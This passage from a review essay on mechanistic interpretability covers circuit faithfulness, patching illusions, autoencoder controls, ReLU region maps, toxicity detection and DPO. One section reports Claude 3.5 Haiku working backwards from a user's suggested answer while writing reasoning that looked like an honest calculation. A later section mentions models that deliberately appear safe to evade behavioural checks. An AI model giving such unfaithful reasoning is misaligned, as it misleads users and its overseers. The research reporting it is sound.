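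*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests for alternative circuits in trained language models. The company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used three smaller models and similar questions, each with an intermediate step. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. He repeated the replacement for all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

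The full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of the 32 questions, and random groups never did. On 17 of those 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to produce the same result. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from transferring "Simba".

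The opposite error is to find one circuit where the model has several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles differently, and the usual search methods returned a single circuit that was about as faithful as the separate ones. The results also depend on the units chosen. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task but overlap heavily with those for other tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

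### Patches that open a new path

Researchers often look for a feature by patching along one direction, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their example has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

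y = 2·h2 + h3

The third unit therefore carries x to the output. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, producing a hidden state that no input can produce. This result could be mistaken for proof that the direction carries x.

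Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used an optimiser to find directions that would make the model output the wrong name, one in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that cannot affect later computation.

| Patch | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
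| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

This problem can easily arise in an MLP. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the output.

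In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), developers of the optimisation method object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, removing the inert part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then passes the test too, because the network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same active part. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

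Wu and colleagues also consider a 4.2% rate of changed answers too low to count as a finding, since their own studies often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the right name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The row for the whole MLP is more helpful because it shows that patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction therefore had its effect only when the rest of the layer kept its old values. This is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses this layer to track the names, though patching the direction can still influence the model.

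### Faithfulness scores that depend on the test

Suppose someone proposes that h1 alone explains the original exclusive-or network's answer at (1, 0), and tests this by replacing h2's activation. The correct output is 1. Setting h2 to zero gives an output of 1, a score of 100%. Setting it to its average over the four binary inputs, 0.125, gives 0.25, a score of 25%. Setting it to its value at (1, 1) gives −2, a score of −200%.

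In language models, too, a circuit's score can depend on how it is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Its discoverers had specified the circuit by its connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing individual connections instead, which fits the specification better, raised the median score to well over 100%. Using values from another prompt instead of averages and ablating at every token position each tended to lower the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

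A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. If the model's lead for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1, the circuit recovers 98% of the average lead. But the average of its scores on the two prompts is 538%, because it scores 1,000% on the second. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts separately, a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

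They then asked whether there is a correct circuit to recover, using small transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. In one of these, a connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt, but essential when it is set to zero, which destroys the information. All three search methods they tried recovered the reference circuit perfectly when the search and the reference used the same ablation. The ablation helps define the task, so a faithfulness score is meaningful only together with the ablation that produced it.

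The level of detail can matter even more. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's selected connections with keeping every connection that leaves its components. The second method, which is common, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Removing neurons can give misleading results even with a good random control. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model whose removal reduced the model's lead for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

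### Plausible features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders need a different control, because they can find easily labeled features even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones.

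Most features in the random models responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features became more complex in later layers, but this did not happen in the random models. A random network can keep different words distinguishable, and a label such as "the word *the*" is easy to confirm. A high score therefore shows that a label fits a feature, but not that the model learned to compute that feature.

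*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

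They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some parts of each autoencoder random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's answers. But in one version, the directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that moves this far can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version could learn a good deal, so its high scores are less surprising than they first appear.

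*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs. Researchers can also randomise a single block, or use a checkpoint from partway through training, to find out where an effect comes from.

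### What a map of regions can hide

An exact map of a network's regions is calculated from its weights, so any mistakes come from what people infer from the map. Even a random ReLU network has regions, so a claim about how training affected them needs an untrained control, like the one Black and colleagues used for boundary density.

Pictures of two-dimensional slices can make boundaries look much too far away. If a boundary is 1 unit from an image, its distance within a slice through that image is 1 divided by the length of the boundary's unit normal projected onto the slice. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that length is about √(2/4,096), or 0.022, for a typical random slice, so the boundary appears to be about 45 units away. Slices through training images can distort distances in the same way, although they are not random. A slice can also hide most of a region's neighbours.

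Estimates of boundary density depend on the size of the neighbourhood. In the exclusive-or network, changing the radius can reverse which of two inputs seems to have more boundaries near it:

| Input | Distances to the boundaries | Boundaries within 0.1 | Boundaries within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.07 and 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 | 2 |

An estimate at a single radius is therefore a poor way to rank individual inputs.

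Some boundaries separate regions with the same affine map. For example, two more neurons can replace the direct path in the rewritten network, because −4s = −4·relu(s) + 4·relu(−s). Both neurons switch at s = 0, but the slope of the output doesn't change there. The plane then has four regions by activation pattern but still only three affine maps, and a count of neurons that switch would include this boundary twice. Weighting each boundary by the total change in the Jacobian across it would give this one zero weight, and would make boundaries with small effects count less than those with large effects.

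Finally, a mechanism can't be identified from the density of boundaries. The original and rewritten networks have equally dense boundaries everywhere but respond to ablation in opposite ways. Even the effect of moving a boundary is hard to interpret, because the move also changes the function. For example, raising the threshold of h2 from 1.5 to 1.6 also changes the third rule from 8 − 4s to 8.6 − 4s.

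### When the function determines the weights

The rewritten network is possible only because of its direct path or extra neurons. Suppose we know that a network has exactly two hidden ReLU neurons and no direct path. To compute the exclusive-or function, it needs one neuron's boundary at s = 0.5 and the other's at s = 1.5, and each neuron can be on either above or below its boundary. The four combinations would give the output a slope of 0, −2, 6 or 4 below s = 0.5. The actual slope is 0, which is possible only if both neurons are on above their boundaries. The function therefore determines the weights, apart from the order of the neurons and the scale of each one. (Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight changes nothing.)

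Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extend this to deep networks. They prove that every layered architecture with at least two units in its input and in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function determines in this sense, meaning that all the weights can change slightly without leaving the set. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem does not imply that most trained networks have such weights. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks from which no neuron can be removed, but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

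Where the theorem applies, a complete map of the function's regions and rules contains as much information as the weights, which removes the ambiguity between the two exclusive-or networks. The map must cover every input, not just a dataset, and the architecture must be known, because a wider network could compute the same function with duplicated neurons. The theorem also doesn't cover direct paths like those the residual stream gives every transformer. Even the exact weights do not determine a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their network and still found 45,543 labelled circuits.

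### Standards of evidence

Palumbo and colleagues used sampling to test four axioms for a valid interpretation, both on single steps and cumulatively, on all the steps so far. An interpretation here is a readable algorithm with a translation between its states and the network's activations. Two axioms require the algorithm's intermediate states to match the translated activations. The other two require the network's answer to stay the same when the algorithm's states are translated back into activations and inserted into the network. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the 2023 analysis of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues has evidence similar to the single-step tests but not to the cumulative ones.

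A claim that regions carry meaning soon fails if it simply uses activation patterns in place of activations. In the earlier network with g = relu(h1 + h2 − 1), both first-layer neurons are on for any input in the square between 0 and 1, but g is on for only half of the square, so the first layer's pattern cannot predict the second's better than chance there. Replacing activations with typical ones from the same region can also change the network's answer. In the original exclusive-or network, an input with s = 0.6 has the hidden activations (0.1, 0) and an output of 0.2, but replacing them with (0.5, 0), a typical point in the same region, gives an output of 1. A region-based explanation would have to include the activation's position within the region, as Shafran and colleagues' clusters do with their offsets.

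Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers once had to learn that finding a selective neuron did not explain how the brain recognises objects. Their examples from artificial networks are mostly neurons, features and circuits, but each principle raises a question about regions:

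| Principle | Question for a claim about regions |
|---|---|
| Results depend on measurement | Does the finding survive a different radius or slice? |
| The choice of unit is a hypothesis | Would directions or single neurons explain the result equally well? |
| A network may not use the information it represents | Does crossing the boundary change the output? |
| A causal effect doesn't establish a role | Does moving the boundary have the effect that the explanation implies? |
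| Separate roles don't make a mechanism | How do boundaries in one layer affect those in the next? |
| A good explanation should identify what stays constant | Do networks trained from other starting weights group the same inputs? |

These standards still allow more than one valid explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not expect a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one, and the best choice depends on what someone wants to explain or control. This is a good argument for keeping both accounts, but it doesn't make every explanation acceptable. The three rules correctly describe both exclusive-or networks, while "at least one, but not both" correctly describes what the hidden neurons do in only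 one of them.

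## What each account has achieved on language models

Nobody can list the regions of a large language model or draw its complete circuit, so researchers judge both accounts by what their methods can do. A method may predict a property of a text from the model's activations, such as whether the text is toxic. It may also change the model's behaviour or explain how that behaviour arises. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and subtracting a vector can make a model less abusive without revealing how it produced the abuse.

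### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, tried to detect toxic text from the partitions of a model's MLPs. For each token, they recorded the share of each layer's neurons that were on and the distance to the nearest partition boundary. Across all tokens, they then took the average, minimum, maximum and spread of the share, and the average, minimum and spread of the distance. This gave seven numbers per layer, or 224 for Llama2-7B, and a simple classifier learned to recognise toxic text from them.

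The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Classifier | AUC | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Best of six ready-made toxicity classifiers | 82.1% | 0.008 |
| Region measurements, first three layers of Llama2-7B | 94.7% | 0.005 |
| Region measurements, all layers of Llama2-7B | 99.2% | 0.061 |
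| Region measurements, all layers of Mistral-7B | 98.5% | 0.066 |

These scores are surprisingly high, because the seven numbers don't record which neurons are on. But the comparison favours the new method. Its classifier was trained on the same mixture of texts used to test it, unlike the ready-made classifiers. Balestriero and colleagues also made many of the toxic texts by inserting a toxic sentence at a random point in an ordinary document, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that a sentence was out of place. Inserting harmless sentences into the non-toxic documents would have ruled this out.

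The measurements can also be used to identify the source of a text. A linear classifier used them to pick out clean Wikipedia comments from a mixture that included code, legal texts and patents, with an AUC above 98%. If most toxic texts in a test set are comments and most harmless ones are not, a classifier can therefore score well on toxicity detection largely by recognising comments. In a further test that added clean comments to the harmless texts, the AUC for toxicity detection was 89.8% for Llama2-7B and 88.1% for Mistral-7B. Balestriero and colleagues describe their main test set as containing clean comments too, so it is unclear why the scores on the two tests differ so much.

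On Jigsaw, a public competition to classify Wikipedia comments, the measurements scored 99.88%, against 98.85% for the best entry. But the researchers found toxic comments in the training data that human raters had labelled clean. If the test labels contain similar errors, even a perfect detector should lose some points, so a score this close to 100% needs an independent replication, and none appears to exist.

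The most important missing baseline is a linear probe on the model's activations. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained one on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, and it classified 94% of Jigsaw comments correctly. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, got more than 91% with each of four models. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the proportion of toxic comments, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they make it doubtful that detecting toxicity requires region measurements.

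Toxicity may also be an easy property to detect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what a toxicity probe responds to and finds that a few features for derogatory words in the earliest layers largely explain its confidence at all 25 layers. This fits the good results that Balestriero and colleagues got from three layers. The same kind of analysis gave weak and noisy results for sentiment and reasoning.

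Circuit researchers have also had disappointing results with detection. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A probe on the original activations can use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which makes this result less surprising. It is still serious for a tool meant to isolate a model's concepts, since harmful intent is the kind of concept that safety researchers most want to find.

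### Region density and reasoning

An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current token and earlier ones. If three tokens contribute, the output lies in a triangle, and with more tokens it can vary in more dimensions. The same number of hyperplanes can make more regions in a space with more dimensions, so a single layer of 50 neurons can make at most 1,276 regions in two dimensions and 20,876 in three. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed that prompts that spread attention over more tokens therefore let the MLPs use a finer partition, and that this improves reasoning.

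Among small networks trained on a sine wave, those with more regions fit it more closely. For language models, Cosentino and Shekkizhar measured what they called the intrinsic dimension instead of counting regions. They counted the tokens that received an attention weight above 0.1 in each head and added up the counts over a layer's heads. The weights in a head add up to 1, so at most nine tokens per head can pass this threshold, however long the prompt is.

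They put one to ten example questions and answers before each of about 300 questions that Llama 3 models had answered wrongly. The models answered more questions correctly when the examples had raised the last layer's count more. The first layer's count didn't help predict accuracy. Random tokens or shuffled examples raised the last layer's count only slightly or lowered it, and with them the 8-billion-parameter model answered about 40% of the questions correctly.

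The design by itself produces that 40% improvement, because the model had initially answered every question wrong and any change to the prompt could only raise the score. Good examples could also attract attention and improve the answer for separate reasons. To test the proposed cause, researchers would have to vary the spread of attention while keeping the prompt's content fixed. The GSM8K-Zero questions are also a weak test of reasoning because they need no calculation.

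More recent work links reasoning to fewer dimensions. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) finds that the space of representations has nearly as many dimensions as it could, but that a model's internal states during reasoning stay close to a low-dimensional surface within it. The title of *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) states a similar conclusion. The claim that more dimensions mean better reasoning is therefore too simple. Neither paper directly refutes Cosentino and Shekkizhar, though, because a model could spread its attention widely at every step and still follow a low-dimensional path.

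### Reading intermediate layers by their regions

A newer region-based method tries to read what a model has worked out before it answers. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start from the model's last step, which gives each possible next token j the score W_j·z + b_j, where z is the final vector. They divide the space of final vectors into a power diagram with

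μ_j = W_j/2 and ρ_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4

The adjusted distance from z to centre j is then ‖z‖² − (W_j·z + b_j), so each cell contains the vectors for which one token has the highest score. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as such a cell, or a union of cells for a category such as "pet". The definition is exact, but it makes "dog" the set of vectors for which the model would output "dog", and a model can represent dogs when it is not about to output that word.

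They also report that categories such as animals and plants are easier to separate when the test includes the radii. The test uses the radius only in the term ‖μ_j‖² − ρ_j, which equals −b_j by the formulas above. In a model without output biases, this term is zero for every token, so including the radii cannot make the categories easier to separate.

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens is more useful. It takes a vector from an intermediate layer, runs it through the remaining layers with every token attending only to itself, and returns the highest-scoring token. With attention fixed, a model with ReLU neurons and no normalisation is piecewise affine, so each region at the intermediate layer leads to a cell at the end. They treat smooth activation functions as approximately piecewise linear.

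They tested the lens on prompts that mislead a model. One describes a world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city contains the Louvre. The correct answer is still Paris, but models usually named one of the two cities in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers at layer 20, averaged over sets of prompts about Paris, London and Berlin. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to the intermediate vector, and Patchscopes inserts the vector into another prompt.

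| Model | Its own final answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

This is the best evidence so far that the region account can help people read a language model. But the comparison leaves out lenses that require training, and the calculation cuts off all communication between tokens, which the model never does. Finding "Paris" at layer 20 also doesn't show that later layers use it. Ma and Wolfinger acknowledge that they have not yet tried to control a model's behaviour.

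### What preference training changes

Companies often train a model on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method of this kind, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other and discourages large departures from the original model. Lee and colleagues used DPO with 24,576 pairs to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, then looked for what had changed inside it.

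An MLP neuron has incoming weights k_i and an output vector v_i. The layer adds the following to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = Σ m_i·v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i·x)

Lee and colleagues searched for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as their toxicity probe, and found some that promote swear words and insults. On 1,199 provocative prompts, the original model had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting one such neuron's vector from the last layer reduced the score to 0.305, subtracting the probe's direction reduced it to 0.245, and DPO reduced it to 0.208.

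DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Instead, small changes in earlier layers moved the residual stream so that the toxic neurons were less active. Many of these changes were in neurons that were almost off. The activation function in GPT-2 gives such neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the effect of a change to their output vectors. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and one entry of its output vector changes by −0.02, the matching entry of the residual stream moves by +0.002. A thousand such changes would move it by 2.

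Lee and colleagues describe DPO using the idea of regions, which they borrowed from Balestriero and colleagues. They define a neuron's activation region as the set of vectors that turn the neuron on, and say that DPO moves the residual stream out of the toxic neurons' activation regions. Each activation region is one side of a single boundary, so it contains a vast number of affine regions. It is meaningful only because of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which is a fact about the circuit.

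Reduced activation of toxic neurons is a simple and intuitive explanation for the effect of DPO, but it accounts for only a small part of that effect. Yang and colleagues took four original models and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have reproduced most of the effect.

| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons | Share from four larger groups |
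|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into the four larger groups by whether a neuron's output vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative. In these groups, DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, while the others increased it. The four groups leave out the neurons that increased toxicity, which is probably why they sometimes had a larger effect than DPO itself. Their success is therefore partly a result of how they were selected.

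Yang and colleagues ran a better test of the pattern, one that didn't require access to the DPO-trained model. They kept the original weights and shifted neurons' activations according to their alignment with the toxicity probe. At one setting, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did in all four models, although the generated text overlapped less with reference passages. The neuron-level work has therefore explained much of what DPO does and provided a way to change behaviour. But the explanation is now a statistical rule about roughly half of the model's MLP neurons rather than a small circuit.

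### Planning and working backwards

An attribution graph traces influences between features on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Among other things, they examined how it writes rhyming verse. A language model produces one token at a time, so it might improvise each line and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

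The researchers gave Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The graph connected these features to the words leading up to the rhyme and to the rhyme itself. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The Anthropic post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes Claude as choosing the last word and then working out a sentence that leads there.

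In this example, the interventions matter more than the graph. A feature for "rabbit" could be active at the line break only because "carrot" appears in the first line, but that would not explain why changing the feature there makes the model write a different line that leads to a new ending.

In the second finding, the model's written reasoning was misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't reliably compute such a cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. Someone reading only the output might suspect that Haiku had worked backwards,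 but the graph showed how it reached 0.8.

The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even the graphs for those examples capture only part of the mechanism. The findings therefore show that a production model can plan ahead and work backwards, but not how often it does either.

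### A lens that averages over contexts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers introduce the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's later outputs and averages this effect over many contexts. The researchers propose that the resulting representations work like the "global workspace" described in a theory of the brain. In that theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to thoughts that people can describe and control.

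The lens combines elements of both accounts. Each Jacobian describes the network's behaviour near one input, as in the region account. Averaging the Jacobians gives one direction with a fixed meaning, as in the circuit account. The average is informative only if the local effects mostly agree. In the exclusive-or network, the Jacobians at the four binary inputs are (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 2) and (−4, −4). Their average is (0, 0), so a lens of this kind would show no effect of either input on the answer. Ma and Wolfinger also raise the concern that the lens's results depend on how many concepts the researcher allows to be active, and that more than one decomposition is possible.

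### Whether the effort is worthwhile

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that mechanistic interpretability had produced almost no returns and that researchers should put fewer resources into it. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce a modern model's behaviour to an explanation a person can hold in mind, because its weights fill terabytes. Even if someone did, they argue, the explanation would leave out the rare cases where safety problems tend to arise.

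They support this with earlier disappointing results. Besides DeepMind's autoencoders, they cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found components involved in one task, but these performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The indirect-object circuits that failed to reproduce GPT-2's mistakes fit the same pattern, as does the first explanation of DPO.

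The argument about length is weaker against explanations of single behaviours. The graph of the rhyme does not compress Haiku's weights, but it doesn't need to, because it explains only one behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott also omit the *Biology* findings from their history, although Anthropic had published them two months earlier.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks has worked on himself, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how they arise. The toxicity results partly support the recommendation, because Lee and colleagues nearly halved the toxicity score by subtracting a probe's direction. But Yang and colleagues used what they had learned about individual neurons to reduce toxicity further than probe subtraction did in all four models. Their method did so even without a probe, although the version with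 a probe reached the lowest scores.

In a more general reply, Barez and colleagues argue for looking inside models because some failures may not show in behaviour until it is too late. They consider current behavioural safety measures unreliable against a model that deliberately appears safe. They present mechanistic interpretability as one method among many, and warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. They also separate "pragmatic" research, which aims at useful interventions, from "ambitious" research, which aims at a complete understanding. DeepMind's result is mainly evidence against autoencoders as a practical tool for detection, and weaker evidence on whether they can help trace a computation.

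The region account has produced fewer useful results than the circuit account. Researchers have used it to predict toxicity and to recover facts that a model failed to output. Shafran and colleagues altered a language model's answers by moving its activations between clusters. This is the closest the region account has come to changing a model's behaviour, but those clusters are not affine regions. Nobody appears to have used affine regions to trace a language model's answer through its intermediate steps, as Lindsey and colleagues used circuits to do for the rhyme.
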